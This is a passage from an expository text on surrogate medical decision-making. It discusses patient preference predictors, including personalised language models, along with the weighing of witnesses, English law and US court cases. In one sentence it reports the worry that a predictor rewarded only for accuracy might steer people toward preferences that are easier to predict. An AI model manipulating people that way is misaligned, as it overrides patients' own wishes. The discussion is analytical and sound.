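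How accurately even a perfect model of this kind can predict Anna's choice depends on how much people like her agree. If 62% of them would accept dialysis, the best guess is that Anna would too, and that guess has a 62% chance of being right. The model's average accuracy across all patients could be much higher, but that wouldn't make its prediction about Anna more reliable.

Which patients the errors affect matters, as well as how many errors there are. Suppose 70% of a group would accept a treatment and a model predicts that everyone would. The model is wrong about all of the 30% who would refuse. Relatives who are right 68% of the time make slightly more mistakes overall, but if they predict both answers equally well, they still have a 68% chance of being right about a patient who would refuse. A hospital that judged both methods by average accuracy would choose the model, and all the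 errors would then affect patients with unusual wishes.

### A model trained on Anna

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose a predictor that could identify a patient whose wishes differ from those of most similar people. They imagine S, a 26-year-old woman who has been in a persistent vegetative state for months after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. A survey might show that most young women like her would not want tube feeding to continue, while a model trained on her own writing and recorded choices might indicate that she probably would.

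The model would be a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. Developers would then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a much smaller amount of text that S wrote or that describes her. Earp and his co-authors, who include Rid and Wendler, call the result a "digital psychological twin" that doctors could question about her preferences.

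The material proposed for training a model to predict a patient's choices includes her own writing, such as emails and posts, and the past treatment decisions in her health records. It also includes answers she gave, while competent, to questions about imagined illnesses. A phone game that made her trade one good against another might reveal values she would have struggled to put into words. After she lost capacity, relatives could answer questions about her. Developers could also start with a model already trained on population surveys, then use the personal material to refine its group prediction.

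Material from relatives needs the most caution. If Anna's sister unknowingly describes her own wishes as Anna's, a model trained on that description will reproduce the mistake. The sister may then take the model's output as independent confirmation.

Earp and colleagues want the model to predict more than whether the patient would want a treatment. It would also predict how certain she would be, how strongly she would feel, and how she would want others to make the decision, including how far to involve her family. For Anna, this could help with the question of leeway. The model might provide strong evidence that she wanted her sister to decide but only weak evidence about dialysis, in which case her sister's own judgement would matter more.

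### What the tests have found

In the 2024 paper, Earp and colleagues write that a personalised predictor need only be somewhat more accurate than human proxies, whose accuracy "seems to hover around chance". If chance means a coin toss, this standard is too low, because the whole confidence interval around the proxies' 68% accuracy lies above 60%. A new predictor should also be more accurate than a fixed guess at the most common answer, and a personalised one should be more accurate than a model that uses only the patient's age, religion and similar characteristics.

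The group had not finished or formally tested a detailed prototype of its own when it answered its critics in April 2026. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report a preliminary prototype that other researchers built with somewhat different machine-learning methods and described in *NEJM AI*. Those researchers include Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had earlier called it overly optimistic to expect such a system soon. Their prototype reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, which they describe as "on par with or better than" typical estimates for human proxies.

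"On par" is the better-supported half of that description, because 70.6% lies within the 2006 review's confidence interval for human proxies and the baseline estimates come from earlier publications about other patients and other questions. A fairer comparison would have relatives of the same participants predict the same answers. "Up to" indicates that 70.6% was the best result among the versions of the prototype.

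A second study, cited by Earp and colleagues, used interviews to personalise a language model, which then predicted people's general preferences, attitudes and values with a reported accuracy of about 85%. Their reply describes the model as approaching the consistency with which people repeat their own answers after two weeks. What the 85% means depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of people's own consistency, and they repeat 80% of their answers, the model gets only 68% right. A model that predicts political attitudes well also may not predict choices about dialysis well. Earp and colleagues think it reasonable to expect the ability to carry over but agree that somebody has to test this.

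People's consistency is a sensible baseline for a predictor's accuracy, but not a strict upper limit. If Anna were asked about dialysis on many separate days and accepted on 80% of them, her answers on any two days would match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicted "accept" would be right 80% of the time. A good predictor can therefore be a better guide to Anna's usual answer than a single answer from her. Her sister would still not know which days should count, which is the problem with moods and moments discussed earlier.

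No test can check the most important prediction, which is what Anna would have said about dialysis. She can't confirm it now, and she never will if her doctors withhold treatment. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind. Earp and colleagues accept this and recommend testing models the way researchers test relatives, by comparing predictions with what competent people say about imagined cases. Where possible, they would also compare predictions from earlier data with what patients said shortly before losing capacity and again after recovering it. Johansson and Broström's argument applies to all these tests, because a model that perfectly reproduces what people tell researchers predicts their statements, including the ill-informed ones.

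*Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) describes the field as a race towards increasingly complex models, driven by the assumption that more data and better methods will bring predictions closer to patients' unknown wishes. Researchers can easily check this assumption by reporting simpler baselines alongside each new model. If a personalised model were right 71% of the time and a survey-based one 70%, few patients would think the improvement justified letting a hospital read their emails.

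### Are they Anna's reasons?

Accuracy may not be enough to justify relying on a prediction. In *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions on Behalf of Unrepresented Patients?*, Sharadin (2019) comments on the case of Mr T, a black man of 88 whose throat cancer has spread to his brain. He can't speak and has no family or friends. He will probably die within weeks without a feeding tube and an opening in his windpipe, and within six months even with them. One of his doctors cites research in which black patients tended to prefer more treatment at the end of life, and asks whether the team should conclude that Mr T would want the procedures. A colleague doubts that figures about a population should settle the question.

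Many people worry about basing a patient's care on broad correlations with race, age or social position. According to *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a decision should reflect the patient's own values instead. The philosopher Stephen John has defended a strict version of this view, which Earp and colleagues summarise in their 2024 paper. On John's view, a decision for someone who has lost capacity should rest only on reasons, values and evidence that the person considered or would have considered. Mr T might have cared about pain, or about living until a certain date, but he is very unlikely to have reasoned that he should have a feeding tube because other black men want one.

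Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, compares predicting a patient's choice from group statistics to sentencing an offender by the reoffending rate of his race. Sharadin argues that a court should consider what inclines that offender to reoffend, and a doctor should consider what inclines that patient to want resuscitation.

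The comparison is powerful, but the offender and the court want different things, whereas Mr T's doctors are trying to give him what he wants. The offender can demand to be judged on his own conduct even if that makes the court's forecasts worse. If Mr T's doctors refuse to look at useful evidence, he suffers from the worse guess. The objection still applies to unusual patients. A black man who wanted no more treatment would have a legitimate complaint if doctors overrode the few signs of his own wishes because of what other black men prefer. Rid and Wendler themselves warn of the danger of stereotyping.

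Wendler, with Jardas and Wasserman, also defends the predictor at length in *Autonomy-based criticisms of the patient preference predictor* (2022). One possible defence is that many patients want such data used. Mr T's doctor mentions a survey in which 78.9% of patients would want aggregate data to play a part in decisions about them. For a patient who holds that view, consulting the predictor respects a wish about how others should decide. But if Anna never expressed the view, her sister can attribute it to her only because most people hold it, and critics who object to inferring treatment wishes from a majority will object to this inference too. Doctors could avoid this problem by asking people in advance whether they want such data used, as with leeway.

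Another defence is to limit the predictor's role. Kusterbeck quotes the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of Earp's co-authors, who suggests that proxies and doctors consult the predictions and "give them some weight". A group figure could then supply the starting probability, which the last section assumed to be 0.40 for Anna refusing dialysis. Anna's sister could replace that guess with a figure from a survey of women who had refused long-term ventilation, then raise or lower it using everything she knows about Anna's reasons. John's strict version forbids even this, and would also forbid much of what relatives ordinarily do. A sister who thinks "nobody who loved the sea like that would want to be stuck in a clinic" is relying on a rough generalisation about people who love the sea.

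Personalised models may not entirely escape the objection, even though they learn from the patient's own words. If people who write short emails tend to refuse dialysis, a model could predict Anna's refusal from the length of her emails. That length would be evidence about Anna, but not one of her reasons for refusing. Starke and Jox similarly objected that such a system could not understand the personal reasoning behind a preference, because doing so requires a shared history with the person. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on what we mean by understanding, and that some preferences don't arise from reasoning.

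Developers could approach the dispute more practically by testing whether the model responds to Anna's reasons. They could give it two versions of her records that differ only in why she refused ventilation. In one she dreaded depending on machines, and in the other she feared losing her voice. If the model predicts the same probability that she would refuse dialysis in both versions, it isn't responding to her reasons, and her sister has good grounds to give its output less weight. A change in the expected direction would show the sensitivity that a proxy needs, though it wouldn't prove understanding in any deep sense.

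### Which facts, and which model?

Even if everyone agrees to use a predictor, somebody has to decide what information goes into it. Sharadin calls this the scope problem. His example is a victim of long-term domestic abuse who has come to believe that she deserves to suffer. If such victims tend to refuse palliative care, a predictor that takes the abuse into account will be more accurate, but it will recommend leaving her in pain because of a belief that is plainly false. He also imagines that preferring American football to basketball predicts end-of-life wishes well. Most of us would let a patient's religion influence the prediction but not her taste in sport, because religion is usually much more central to who she is.

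The endorsed life approach, which looks to the life the patient valued, gives a partial answer. A proxy could disregard a preference that the patient would have disowned once she recognised where it came from. This resolves the abused woman's case if she had started to see through her belief, but helps less if she never did. Using sport as a clue seems unobjectionable if it is a good clue and nobody mistakes it for the patient's reason. Sharadin would disagree, since he thinks it natural to want life-ending decisions to rest on facts central to one's identity.

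The weight problem is how much each input should count. Sharadin doubts that any data could show that for Asian Catholics, always and everywhere, ethnicity should count a third as much as religion. This is less troubling if accuracy is the only aim, because the survey answers determine which weights predict best, and these can differ from group to group. The problem remains when people also want the weights to reflect importance. It also arises for personalised models, because developers can make one kind of material count for more by training on it more times. Earp and colleagues suggest training more times on health records than on shopping history, and testing how this affects accuracy.

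Reasonable people will answer these questions differently and build different models, which may predict different choices for the same patient. Sharadin calls this the problem of multiple reasonable models. He compares it to a dispute over whether a patient's new spouse or her adult child should speak for her, where doctors can ask both to decide together. Similarly, he would give competing reasonable models equal weight and treat each prediction as independent evidence.

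These two instructions can conflict. Suppose two models each give a 70% probability that Anna would accept dialysis, and her sister thought either choice equally likely before consulting them. Averaging the two gives 70%. Treating them as independent evidence means multiplying the odds, (7 / 3) × (7 / 3) = 49 / 9, which gives a probability of about 84%. The higher figure is correct only if the models draw on separate information. If both learned from the same survey, the second adds almost nothing, and 70% is much closer to correct. Sharadin's proposal therefore needs an account of how much information the models share.

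Sharadin thinks personalisation makes the scope problem and the choice between models harder. Developers have to decide whether to train on private emails or only public posts, and from which platforms. Earp and colleagues describe five versions of their predictor, and developers could build each one in many ways. Language models' answers also vary with a question's politeness, punctuation and wording, even when its content is the same. If a doctor asks about "starting dialysis" and a nurse asks about "putting her on a dialysis machine", and they get different answers, neither can claim to have learned what Anna would want. Sharadin adds that a model's success at one kind of prediction, such as forecasting the weather, doesn't show that it will succeed at another, such as predicting whether Anna would accept dialysis.

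Earp and colleagues concede these weaknesses in their 2026 reply, but point out that framing sways people too, and that developers can put the same question in many wordings and combine the answers. The comparison with atmospheric models is somewhat weaker now that a prototype has reached about 70% on medical choices, though that prototype used somewhat different methods, so its result doesn't show that fine-tuned language models would do as well. The instability is still a reason for a proxy to ask the question several ways and to distrust an answer that changes with the wording.

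Sharadin's most serious moral worry is that a system rewarded only for accurate predictions can earn its reward by leading people to prefer what is easier to predict, instead of learning what they already prefer. This may happen when a video platform recommends ever more of the same. The system can't change Anna's preferences while she is unconscious, but some of the proposal's supporters want to use the predictor earlier, to fill in a draft advance directive that the person then approves or corrects. Anna could then have caught mistakes that her sister never would, and might have settled the question of dialysis. But she could also have accepted a suggestion she had never thought about, simply because it was already on the form.

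Suppose a personalised model were available to Anna's sister now, and it predicted correctly 70% of the time, both for people who would accept dialysis and for people who would refuse. It would then be about 2.3 times (0.7 / 0.3) as likely to predict acceptance if Anna would accept as if she would refuse. Before consulting it, the sister put the odds of refusal at 2:1, because Anna dreaded depending on machines. A prediction of acceptance changes those odds to (2 × 0.3) : (1 × 0.7), or 6:7, so the probability of refusal falls from 0.67 to 0.46. That is a large shift for one piece of evidence, and it assumes that the model learned from material the sister hadn't already used. If its main source was the doctor's note that gave her the 0.67, she and the model have interpreted the same note differently, and she should reread it.

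## Whom should the proxy ask, and how much is their word worth?

So far Anna's sister has used her own memories, a doctor's note and a few of their brother's recollections. Suppose she now calls people who knew Anna. A friend remembers Anna saying, after visiting an uncle on dialysis, that she "couldn't live by that timetable". A cousin says Anna would never agree to dialysis. Their brother, close to tears, says of course Anna would want it.

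The friend is reporting something Anna said, while the cousin is giving an opinion about what Anna would want. The brother may also be giving an opinion, or he may be saying what he wants and attributing it to Anna. The sister needs to find out which, because his own wish for Anna to live isn't evidence that she would accept dialysis.

Real proxies draw on all three. For *Grounds for surrogate decision-making in Japanese clinical practice*, Tanaka, Ohnishi and colleagues (2021) interviewed 14 people from the Tokyo suburbs who had made decisions about life-sustaining treatment for an older relative. One recalled half-joking conversations in which the patient mentioned not wanting to live connected to various machines. Another described how the family tried to work out what their father would have chosen after hearing the doctor. In a third kind of answer, the proxy knew the patient had refused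 life support but wanted the patient to live. Fourteen interviews can't show how common this is. These people were also being candid with a researcher, and at the bedside someone with the same wish might sincerely tell a doctor that the patient would want to live.

To reduce the confusion, the sister should ask both "What should we do?" and "What would Anna choose?", because the same person can answer them differently. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes experiments in which people avoided a risk of death more for someone else than for themselves, even when they predicted that the other person's preferences were similar to their own. If the brother says, "I'd start dialysis, but she'd probably refuse," he has separated his wish from his prediction, and the sister can give the prediction more weight.

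### Reports and opinions

A report usually counts for more than an opinion because the sister can interpret it herself. She can ask the friend when Anna made the remark and whether she was joking, then consider it with everything else she knows. She can't do this with the cousin's opinion until she knows what it is based on. It may be based on ten conversations with Anna or on the cousin's own fear of needles, since relatives' predictions tend to lean towards their own wishes. It may also be based on Anna's refusal of ventilation, which the sister has already counted.

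39 Essex Chambers' *Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University LHB v RY and CP* summarises a case about an 81-year-old man who was minimally conscious and had about six months to live. The court had to decide whether doctors should continue deep suctioning through a tube in his windpipe. He could feel pain, and presumably pleasure too. His daughter believed that he "would want everything done". She may have been right, but we can't know from those words alone whether he had ever considered such a treatment. A listener could ask her, "What did he say or do that makes you think so?" If she had particular conversations in mind, she could report them, and others could then examine the evidence for her opinion.

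A witness who can't give any examples may still know something useful. Crutchfield and Scheall include skills as well as facts in the knowledge a surrogate may need, and predicting a particular person is partly a skill. We can recognise a friend's walk without being able to describe it. Someone who lived with Anna for twenty years may know how she would react without remembering any relevant remark she made.

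Someone who has known the person for a long time can also help the proxy interpret a misleading quotation. Suppose Anna's former husband says that she complained about the timetable of everything she joined, including a choir she then sang in every Tuesday for eleven years. The friend quoted Anna accurately, but the sister would misread the quotation without knowing that Anna's complaints about timetables rarely led her to give anything up. The sister could not have learned this from quotations alone.

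An opinion of this kind deserves most weight when the witness has often predicted Anna's choices and then found out whether he was right. The sister can test him on decisions she knows about and he doesn't, such as whether Anna accepted the stairlift. A short test proves little, since someone guessing at random gets both of two yes-or-no questions right a quarter of the time. Even a witness who predicts everyday choices well may not be able to predict a choice between dialysis and death, which he has never seen Anna face.

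### What makes a good witness?

The person closest to Anna may not know the most about her views on dialysis. Suppose she spent one winter driving a neighbour to his dialysis sessions and talked with him about them on the way home. He may know nothing about her nephew or her divorce, but he has heard her thoughts on the treatment. The brother knows that Anna prized her independence, and the neighbour may know whether she thought dialysis patients had lost theirs. The sister needs both, so she should ask each man about the part he knows.

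She should also find out whether a witness heard Anna directly. An aunt may be certain of Anna's wishes because Anna's mother once described them to her. In that case the mother is the real witness, and the aunt can only pass on the mother's impression.

Memory matters most when the meaning depends on the exact words. "I'd hate to be on dialysis" is compatible with accepting it, but "I'd rather die than be on dialysis" isn't, and a friend could easily confuse the two after ten years. The sister could ask where the conversation took place, what prompted it, and whether the friend mentioned it to anyone at the time. A friend who admits she has forgotten the exact words is being careful, and the sister should trust her no less than someone who recites a perfect sentence.

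Nearly everyone worth asking has an interest in the outcome. One relative may have to care for Anna afterwards, another may inherit from her, and a third may be unable to bear losing her. The sister can't exclude them all, because people who don't care whether Anna lives probably don't know her well. She should ask which answer each person's interest favours. If the brother wants Anna to live but reports that she told him she would refuse dialysis, his interest makes the report more credible, because it gave him a reason to keep it to himself. The same report from someone who wanted the inheritance would need more support.

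### Three witnesses or one remark?

Suppose three people each tell the sister whether Anna would accept dialysis, and each has a 70% chance of being right, whichever answer is true. If their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right is:

all three right = 0.7³ = 0.343

exactly two right = 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441

majority right = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three witnesses are each right 70% of the time and judge independently, their majority is right about 78% of the time, because the other two often outvote one witness's mistake. But if all three rely on a single remark that one of them overheard at a dinner, they are right or wrong together, and their majority is right 70% of the time, just like any one of them.

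Agreement among witnesses can mislead when they share a source, as can agreement between two models that learned from one survey. If the sister starts with no view either way, three witnesses who all say that Anna would refuse raise the probability of refusal to 93% if they are independent, but only to 70% if they all rely on the overheard remark.

Now suppose two of them rely on the remark and the third has separate knowledge. The two always agree, so the third witness's knowledge never changes the result of a vote, and the majority is again right only 70% of the time. The sister should count sources instead of votes. When the third witness disagrees, she then has one source on each side and can ask which is better.

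Adding witnesses also makes the majority less reliable if they tend to make the same mistake. If each has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three independent witnesses is right 35% of the time. This could happen if Anna's relatives knew her only as a cheerful host and had never seen how she behaved when she was ill.

To find out how many sources she has, the sister should ask each person separately, "How do you know?", ideally before they talk to one another. If she begins with a family meeting, the most confident relative may speak first and the others may repeat his opinion.

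### When a family decides together

Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*, tested how well families predict a member's choices. They recruited 64 Swiss families, 253 people in total, and randomly chose one member of each to play the patient. The patient imagined eight states of health, such as a coma or kidney failure, and said whether she would want treatment for three life-threatening complications in each. Her relatives first predicted her answers separately, then discussed them and agreed on a joint prediction. The researchers also calculated the majority vote of the separate predictions.

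The same researchers later surveyed people's preferences by telephone. In *Deciding on behalf of others*, Frey, Herzog and Hertwig (2018) asked 2,010 people in Germany and Switzerland to imagine being either an incapacitated patient or a close relative of one, and to rate six ways of making the decision from 1 to 10. The table gives the accuracy found in the family study beside the median ratings.

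| Who decides | Correct predictions | Rating in the patient's role | Rating in the relative's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proxy the patient chose | 68% | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| The family, by discussion | 71% | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| The family, by majority vote | 72% | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| The relative the law would appoint | 70% | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| A statistical rule based on similar patients | not tested | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| A physician | not tested | 2.4 | 2.8 |

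The differences in accuracy are too small to establish that any method is better overall. Even a relative picked at random was right 67% of the time. These families had about three relatives each, and a majority vote of three independent people with that accuracy would be right about 75% of the time. The actual votes were right slightly less often, as we would expect if relatives share some information and some mistakes.

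Deciding together may help more in hard cases. In a third of the scenarios, no more than two thirds of the patients agreed on whether they wanted treatment, and average accuracy fell to 60%. In these scenarios, only the family discussions and votes clearly did better than chance at telling patients who wanted treatment from those who didn't. Anna's case may be similarly hard, so her sister has good reason to talk to the family even if she trusts her own judgement.

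The accuracy of voting depends partly on how ties are counted, and 17% of the votes were ties. Frey and colleagues counted ties as predictions that the patient would refuse treatment, because they expected relatives to overestimate how often patients want it. Counting ties as predictions of acceptance instead lowered accuracy from 71% to 64%. A family that votes therefore needs a rule for ties, and that rule may matter more than whether they vote or talk.

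The survey found that people like both a chosen proxy and a family discussion, but it had no question about combining them. Anna's sister can combine them by listening to the family and then making the decision herself. People in the patient's role would probably welcome this, since they rated both methods highly. Yet in an earlier study that Frey and colleagues cite, only 18% of designated proxies said they planned to seek advice from others in their network.

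A principal can also appoint several proxies. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person in England or Wales can give two or more people a lasting power of attorney, a formal authority that continues after she loses capacity. She can require them to act jointly or allow each to act alone. If the document doesn't specify, the law assumes they must act jointly, so none of them can overrule the others.

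### The duty to consult

In England and Wales, section 4(7) of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires whoever decides what is in a patient's best interests to take certain people's views into account, if it is "practicable and appropriate" to consult them. These are anyone the patient has named for this purpose, anyone caring for her or interested in her welfare, anyone who holds her lasting power of attorney, and any court-appointed deputy. Someone "interested in" her welfare can be a friend as well as a relative.

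The decision-maker must ask these people for their opinions on what would be best for the person and for information about the matters listed in section 4(6). Those matters are the person's past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values likely to influence the person's own decision, and other factors the person would probably consider. The duty applies to doctors and also to anyone acting under a lasting power of attorney. If Anna had appointed her sister as her attorney, her sister would have to consult their brother where practicable and appropriate, but she wouldn't have to obey him. Once she has followed the required steps, she need only reasonably believe that her decision is in Anna's best interests.

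The High Court enforced this duty in the case of Carl Winspear, a 28-year-old man with cerebral palsy and epilepsy who lacked capacity. He entered hospital with a chest infection at about 3 pm on 2 January 2011, his mother stayed with him until about 9 pm, and he died late the following evening (39 Essex Chambers, *Elaine Winspear v City Hospitals Sunderland NHS Foundation Trust*, 2015). The hospital had put a do-not-resuscitate notice on his records without first consulting her. Mr Justice Blake ruled that this breached both the Act and the European Convention on Human Rights (Dyer, *Doctors must ask carers before placing DNAR notices on files*, 2015).

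Blake also interpreted "practicable" strictly. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, he held that a telephone call at night can still be practicable, even though it may be less convenient than a meeting in office hours. He regarded consultation as a matter of human dignity, and best interests as broader than clinical judgement. The duty to consult therefore has a purpose beyond collecting accurate predictions, and it could be wrong to leave out Anna's brother even if he had nothing new to report.

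### Messages, posts and privacy

A message from the principal preserves her exact words, so the proxy doesn't have to rely on a witness's memory of them. Mr Justice Hayden (2017) considered such a message in the case of Mrs P, a 72-year-old who lost capacity after a fall in December 2016. In the message, which she signed "Love Mum", she called life without consciousness or thought "a travesty", according to Garden Court Chambers' *Salford Royal NHS Foundation Trust v (1) Mrs P*. Hayden treated the message as a powerful indicator of her wishes and declined the hospital trust's application.

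He didn't rely on the message alone. Mrs P had concealed her health problems from her family, and he thought this supported what she had written. People often exaggerate in messages, so Anna's sister should check whether Anna acted consistently with hers. If Anna once texted a friend, "If I end up on one of those machines, shoot me," she might have been serious, or she might have been joking, as even people who would accept dialysis do. The sister should read the messages before and after it, and ask the friend how she took it at the time.

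Social media posts call for more caution, because people write them for an audience. Suppose Anna shared an article about a man who climbed a mountain between dialysis sessions. She may have admired how he lived, or she may just have known him from school. A post explaining what she would want for herself would be much better evidence. The sister can infer almost nothing from the absence of a post about dialysis, since most people never write one.

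Ten years of messages also contain support for almost any theory. If the sister searches for "machine" and "trapped", she will find more evidence of refusal than if she searches for "nephew" and "worth it". She should choose search terms that could turn up evidence for either answer, and note what she finds for each.

But she should first ask whether Anna would have wanted her to search at all. Under section 4(6), a decision-maker must consider a person's wishes only so far as they are "reasonably ascertainable", which doesn't require reading everything the person ever wrote. Mrs P's concealment was evidence of what she wanted, but it also suggests that she didn't want her family to know everything about her health. Similarly, Anna may have trusted her sister to decide about dialysis but not wanted her to read about the divorce. The people who wrote to Anna also have an interest in privacy,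 and they never agreed to let her sister read their letters.

The least intrusive approach is to ask people for messages they already have. Mrs P's message was presumably to one of her children, who could show it to the court without opening her other correspondence. Anna's sister could ask the friend to forward any messages about illness or dependence. If that isn't enough, she could ask someone Anna trusted to search Anna's phone for those subjects only. The case for reading more is stronger when the messages might settle whether Anna lives and other evidence hasn't already answered the question.

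Asking questions can invade privacy too. If the sister tells a former colleague that Anna's kidneys have failed, he learns something Anna might have kept from him. She could instead ask whether Anna ever talked about living with a long illness, and explain why she is asking only if he seems to know something useful.

### Can she defer to someone who knows better?

Suppose the colleague who has predicted Anna's decisions for years has an 85% chance of being right about dialysis, the sister and brother each have a 60% chance, and their errors are independent. A majority vote would be right about 77% of the time, which is worse than the colleague alone. Frey and colleagues warn of a similar problem, known as a hidden profile, in which one person has key information and doesn't share it. The group may then do worse than that person would have done alone.

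If the colleague says that Anna would refuse and the sister thinks Anna would accept, the sister should still follow his answer. Suppose both choices seemed equally likely before either of them gave an opinion. The odds that he is right are then (0.85 × 0.40) : (0.15 × 0.60), or 0.34 : 0.09, which gives a probability of 79%. Her disagreement lowers the probability from 85%, but refusal is still the more likely choice.

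So a proxy may adopt a better informed witness's answer as her own, as she does when she accepts a doctor's account of the medical facts. But she can't transfer her authority to the witness. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a lasting power of attorney can't allow its holder to appoint a substitute, and the holder must herself reasonably believe that the decision is in the principal's best interests. Anna's sister therefore has to know why she trusts the colleague, and neither his confidence nor her relief that somebody else has an answer is a sufficient reason.

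She also needs to find out which of Anna's wishes he knows more about. He may predict very well whether Anna would accept dialysis but have no idea how much leeway Anna wanted her sister to have.

The sister, too, may have information the colleague lacks. Before deferring to him, she should tell him about the doctor's note and the breathing mask, as far as Anna's privacy allows, and ask him again. If he already knew about them or can explain why they don't change his mind, she has more reason to accept his answer. If he says he didn't know Anna wore the mask for four years, she should wait for his second answer before relying on him.

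## How should conflicting evidence be weighed?

Anna's sister now has conflicting evidence about whether Anna would want dialysis. When the friend repeated Anna's remark that she "couldn't live by that timetable", the sister realised that she had also been at the lunch where Anna said it, after visiting their uncle. But two years ago, after that lunch and after signing her directive, Anna had six months of hard chemotherapy for cancer. She was sick for days after every session and never asked to stop. The remark suggests that she would refuse dialysis, but the way she handled chemotherapy suggests that she would put up with a great deal to stay alive.

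### What Anna wanted and what should happen

If the sister says, "On balance, we should start dialysis," she could mean that Anna would probably have accepted it. A letter from Anna could prove that wrong. Or she could mean that Anna would probably have refused, but that saving her life matters more than following her wishes. A letter refusing dialysis wouldn't disprove this, because it is a claim about how much Anna's wishes should count, not about what they were.

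In the Court of Protection's *Briggs v The Walton Centre NHS Trust & Another* (2016), Mr Justice Charles separated the question of what a patient would have wanted from the question of how much weight that should carry. Paul Briggs suffered severe brain damage in a road accident in July 2015. Seventeen months later he was minimally conscious and depended on tube feeding. His doctors wanted to move him to a rehabilitation unit. His family wanted him to go to a hospice, where the feeding would stop and he would die. He had made no binding advance refusal. Charles was sure that Briggs would have refused the feeding. He then decided that this outweighed the very strong presumption in favour of preserving life and every other reason to continue.

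He needed both steps because English law doesn't make the patient's probable choice decisive. Section 4(6) of the Mental Capacity Act doesn't set how much weight the patient's wishes and values should get.

A decision-maker who doesn't keep the two questions separate can let the answer to one influence the answer to the other. Hilda Peter was 65 and in a persistent vegetative state, and her guardian needed a state ombudsman's approval to remove her feeding tube. The ombudsman said he was "convinced" she would not have wanted to go on living this way. He still refused, because he thought the law allowed removal only for patients with about a year to live. On appeal, according to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Matter of Peter by Johanning* (1987), he argued instead that there wasn't enough evidence of what she wanted. He may have meant only that his own conviction fell short of legal proof.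 But anyone who has already decided that a tube should stay will find it easy to conclude that the evidence of the patient's wishes is weak.

Anna's sister wants Anna to live, and that could affect her estimate without her noticing. Suppose the evidence makes it 80% likely that Anna would refuse dialysis, but her sister says 60% because a mistake could kill Anna. If she also insists on being very sure before she withholds dialysis, she has counted the danger twice. And when she tells their brother "it's only 60%", he will think the figure reflects only the evidence about Anna's wishes, when it also reflects her sister's concern about a mistake. She could check her estimate by asking what figure she would give if Anna's life didn't depend on it, for instance if she were making a small bet on what Anna would say.

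### What counts as evidence, and what it is worth

*Matter of Conroy* (Supreme Court of New Jersey, 1985) concerned Claire Conroy, an 84-year-old nursing-home resident with severe dementia, whose nephew wanted doctors to remove her feeding tube. She could no longer speak, but she sometimes smiled when someone combed her hair. Her nephew had already refused an amputation that surgeons thought necessary to save her life, because he was confident that she wouldn't have wanted it, and she survived without it. She died with the tube in place while the case was on appeal, but the court ruled anyway because the question would come up again.

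Siegal (1986) reports that the evidence the court in *In re Conroy* was willing to consider included a living will, spoken instructions to a relative, friend or doctor, and the appointment of a proxy. It also included the patient's reactions to other people's treatment, her religious beliefs, and any consistent pattern in her earlier decisions about her own care. The value of this evidence could vary with how mature the patient was at the time, how long ago she spoke or acted, and how consistent, thoughtful and specific her statements or actions were.

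The list lets in almost anything, so weighing the evidence depends mostly on the marks of reliability. The court didn't rank them, so a proxy has to judge for herself when, for example, the most specific statement is also the oldest. The court did expect a lot of evidence. Conroy's nephew had known her for more than fifty years and had no motive except her interests, yet the judges held that the record didn't establish what she would have wanted.

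**Words against conduct.** Conduct often deserves more weight than words because it requires some sacrifice. Anna endured six months of nausea during chemotherapy but gave up nothing to make her remark at lunch. But conduct alone doesn't show why someone acted. Anna may have endured the treatment because she would accept almost any suffering to live, or because she knew when it would stop. If she told a nurse in the fifth month, "I can only do this because it ends in March," her conduct would be much weaker evidence that she would accept a treatment that may never end. So the sister should look for words that explain the conduct before she weighs words against conduct.

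A polite gesture can also be mistaken for a commitment. In the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Matter of Jobes* (1987), Nancy Jobes, who was in her early thirties, had been unconscious since an operation in 1980. Her cousin testified that she had once asked about a card he carried, which refused heroic measures after a massive injury. His wife sent her one, and she thanked them for it in a note at Christmas. Nobody ever found the card. If she had signed it and carried it in her purse for four years, that would have been strong evidence. Her thank-you note is weaker evidence, because most people would thank a relative for something sent in the post, whatever they thought of it.

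Old evidence is weaker than recent evidence because people change their minds, but it still supports the same answer. Suppose 80% of people who would refuse a treatment would have made a certain remark about it, compared with 20% of those who would accept. When the remark is fresh, its likelihood ratio in favor of refusal is 4. Ten years later, half of these people have changed so much that their old remarks are unrelated to their present views. If the group was evenly divided throughout, 65% of today's refusers once made the remark, as did 35% of today's accepters. The ratio has fallen to about 1.9, which still favors refusal.

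A friend of Nancy Jobes recalled a conversation from 1971, when Jobes was about 15, in which Jobes said she wouldn't want to live if she were crippled like the children with multiple sclerosis and muscular dystrophy whom the friend looked after. The remark fails three of the marks because it was old, Jobes was young when she made it, and it concerned a different condition.

The most recent evidence isn't always the best, though. A patient who says "just let me go" on the worst night of an illness may be expressing her distress that night more than her values. When old and recent evidence conflict, the sister should look for something that could have changed Anna's mind. If Anna's nephew was born between the lunch and the chemotherapy, her remark at the lunch may reflect a time when she had less to live for. If nothing much happened in between, she may have held both attitudes all along.

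A specific statement is usually more useful to a proxy than a general one, as the surveys comparing refusals of resuscitation with a general preference for comfort showed. But a statement can be specific about a treatment without fitting the patient's condition, or fit the condition without mentioning the treatment. In 1979 Jobes said that she wouldn't want a respirator to keep her alive like a patient with a wasting disease of the nerves. Patients with that disease are usually awake, but by the time a decision was needed, Jobes was permanently unconscious and breathing on her own. She had also remarked that Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a persistent vegetative state, was only "existing". That remark didn't address Jobes's own treatment, but Quinlan's condition was much closer to hers.

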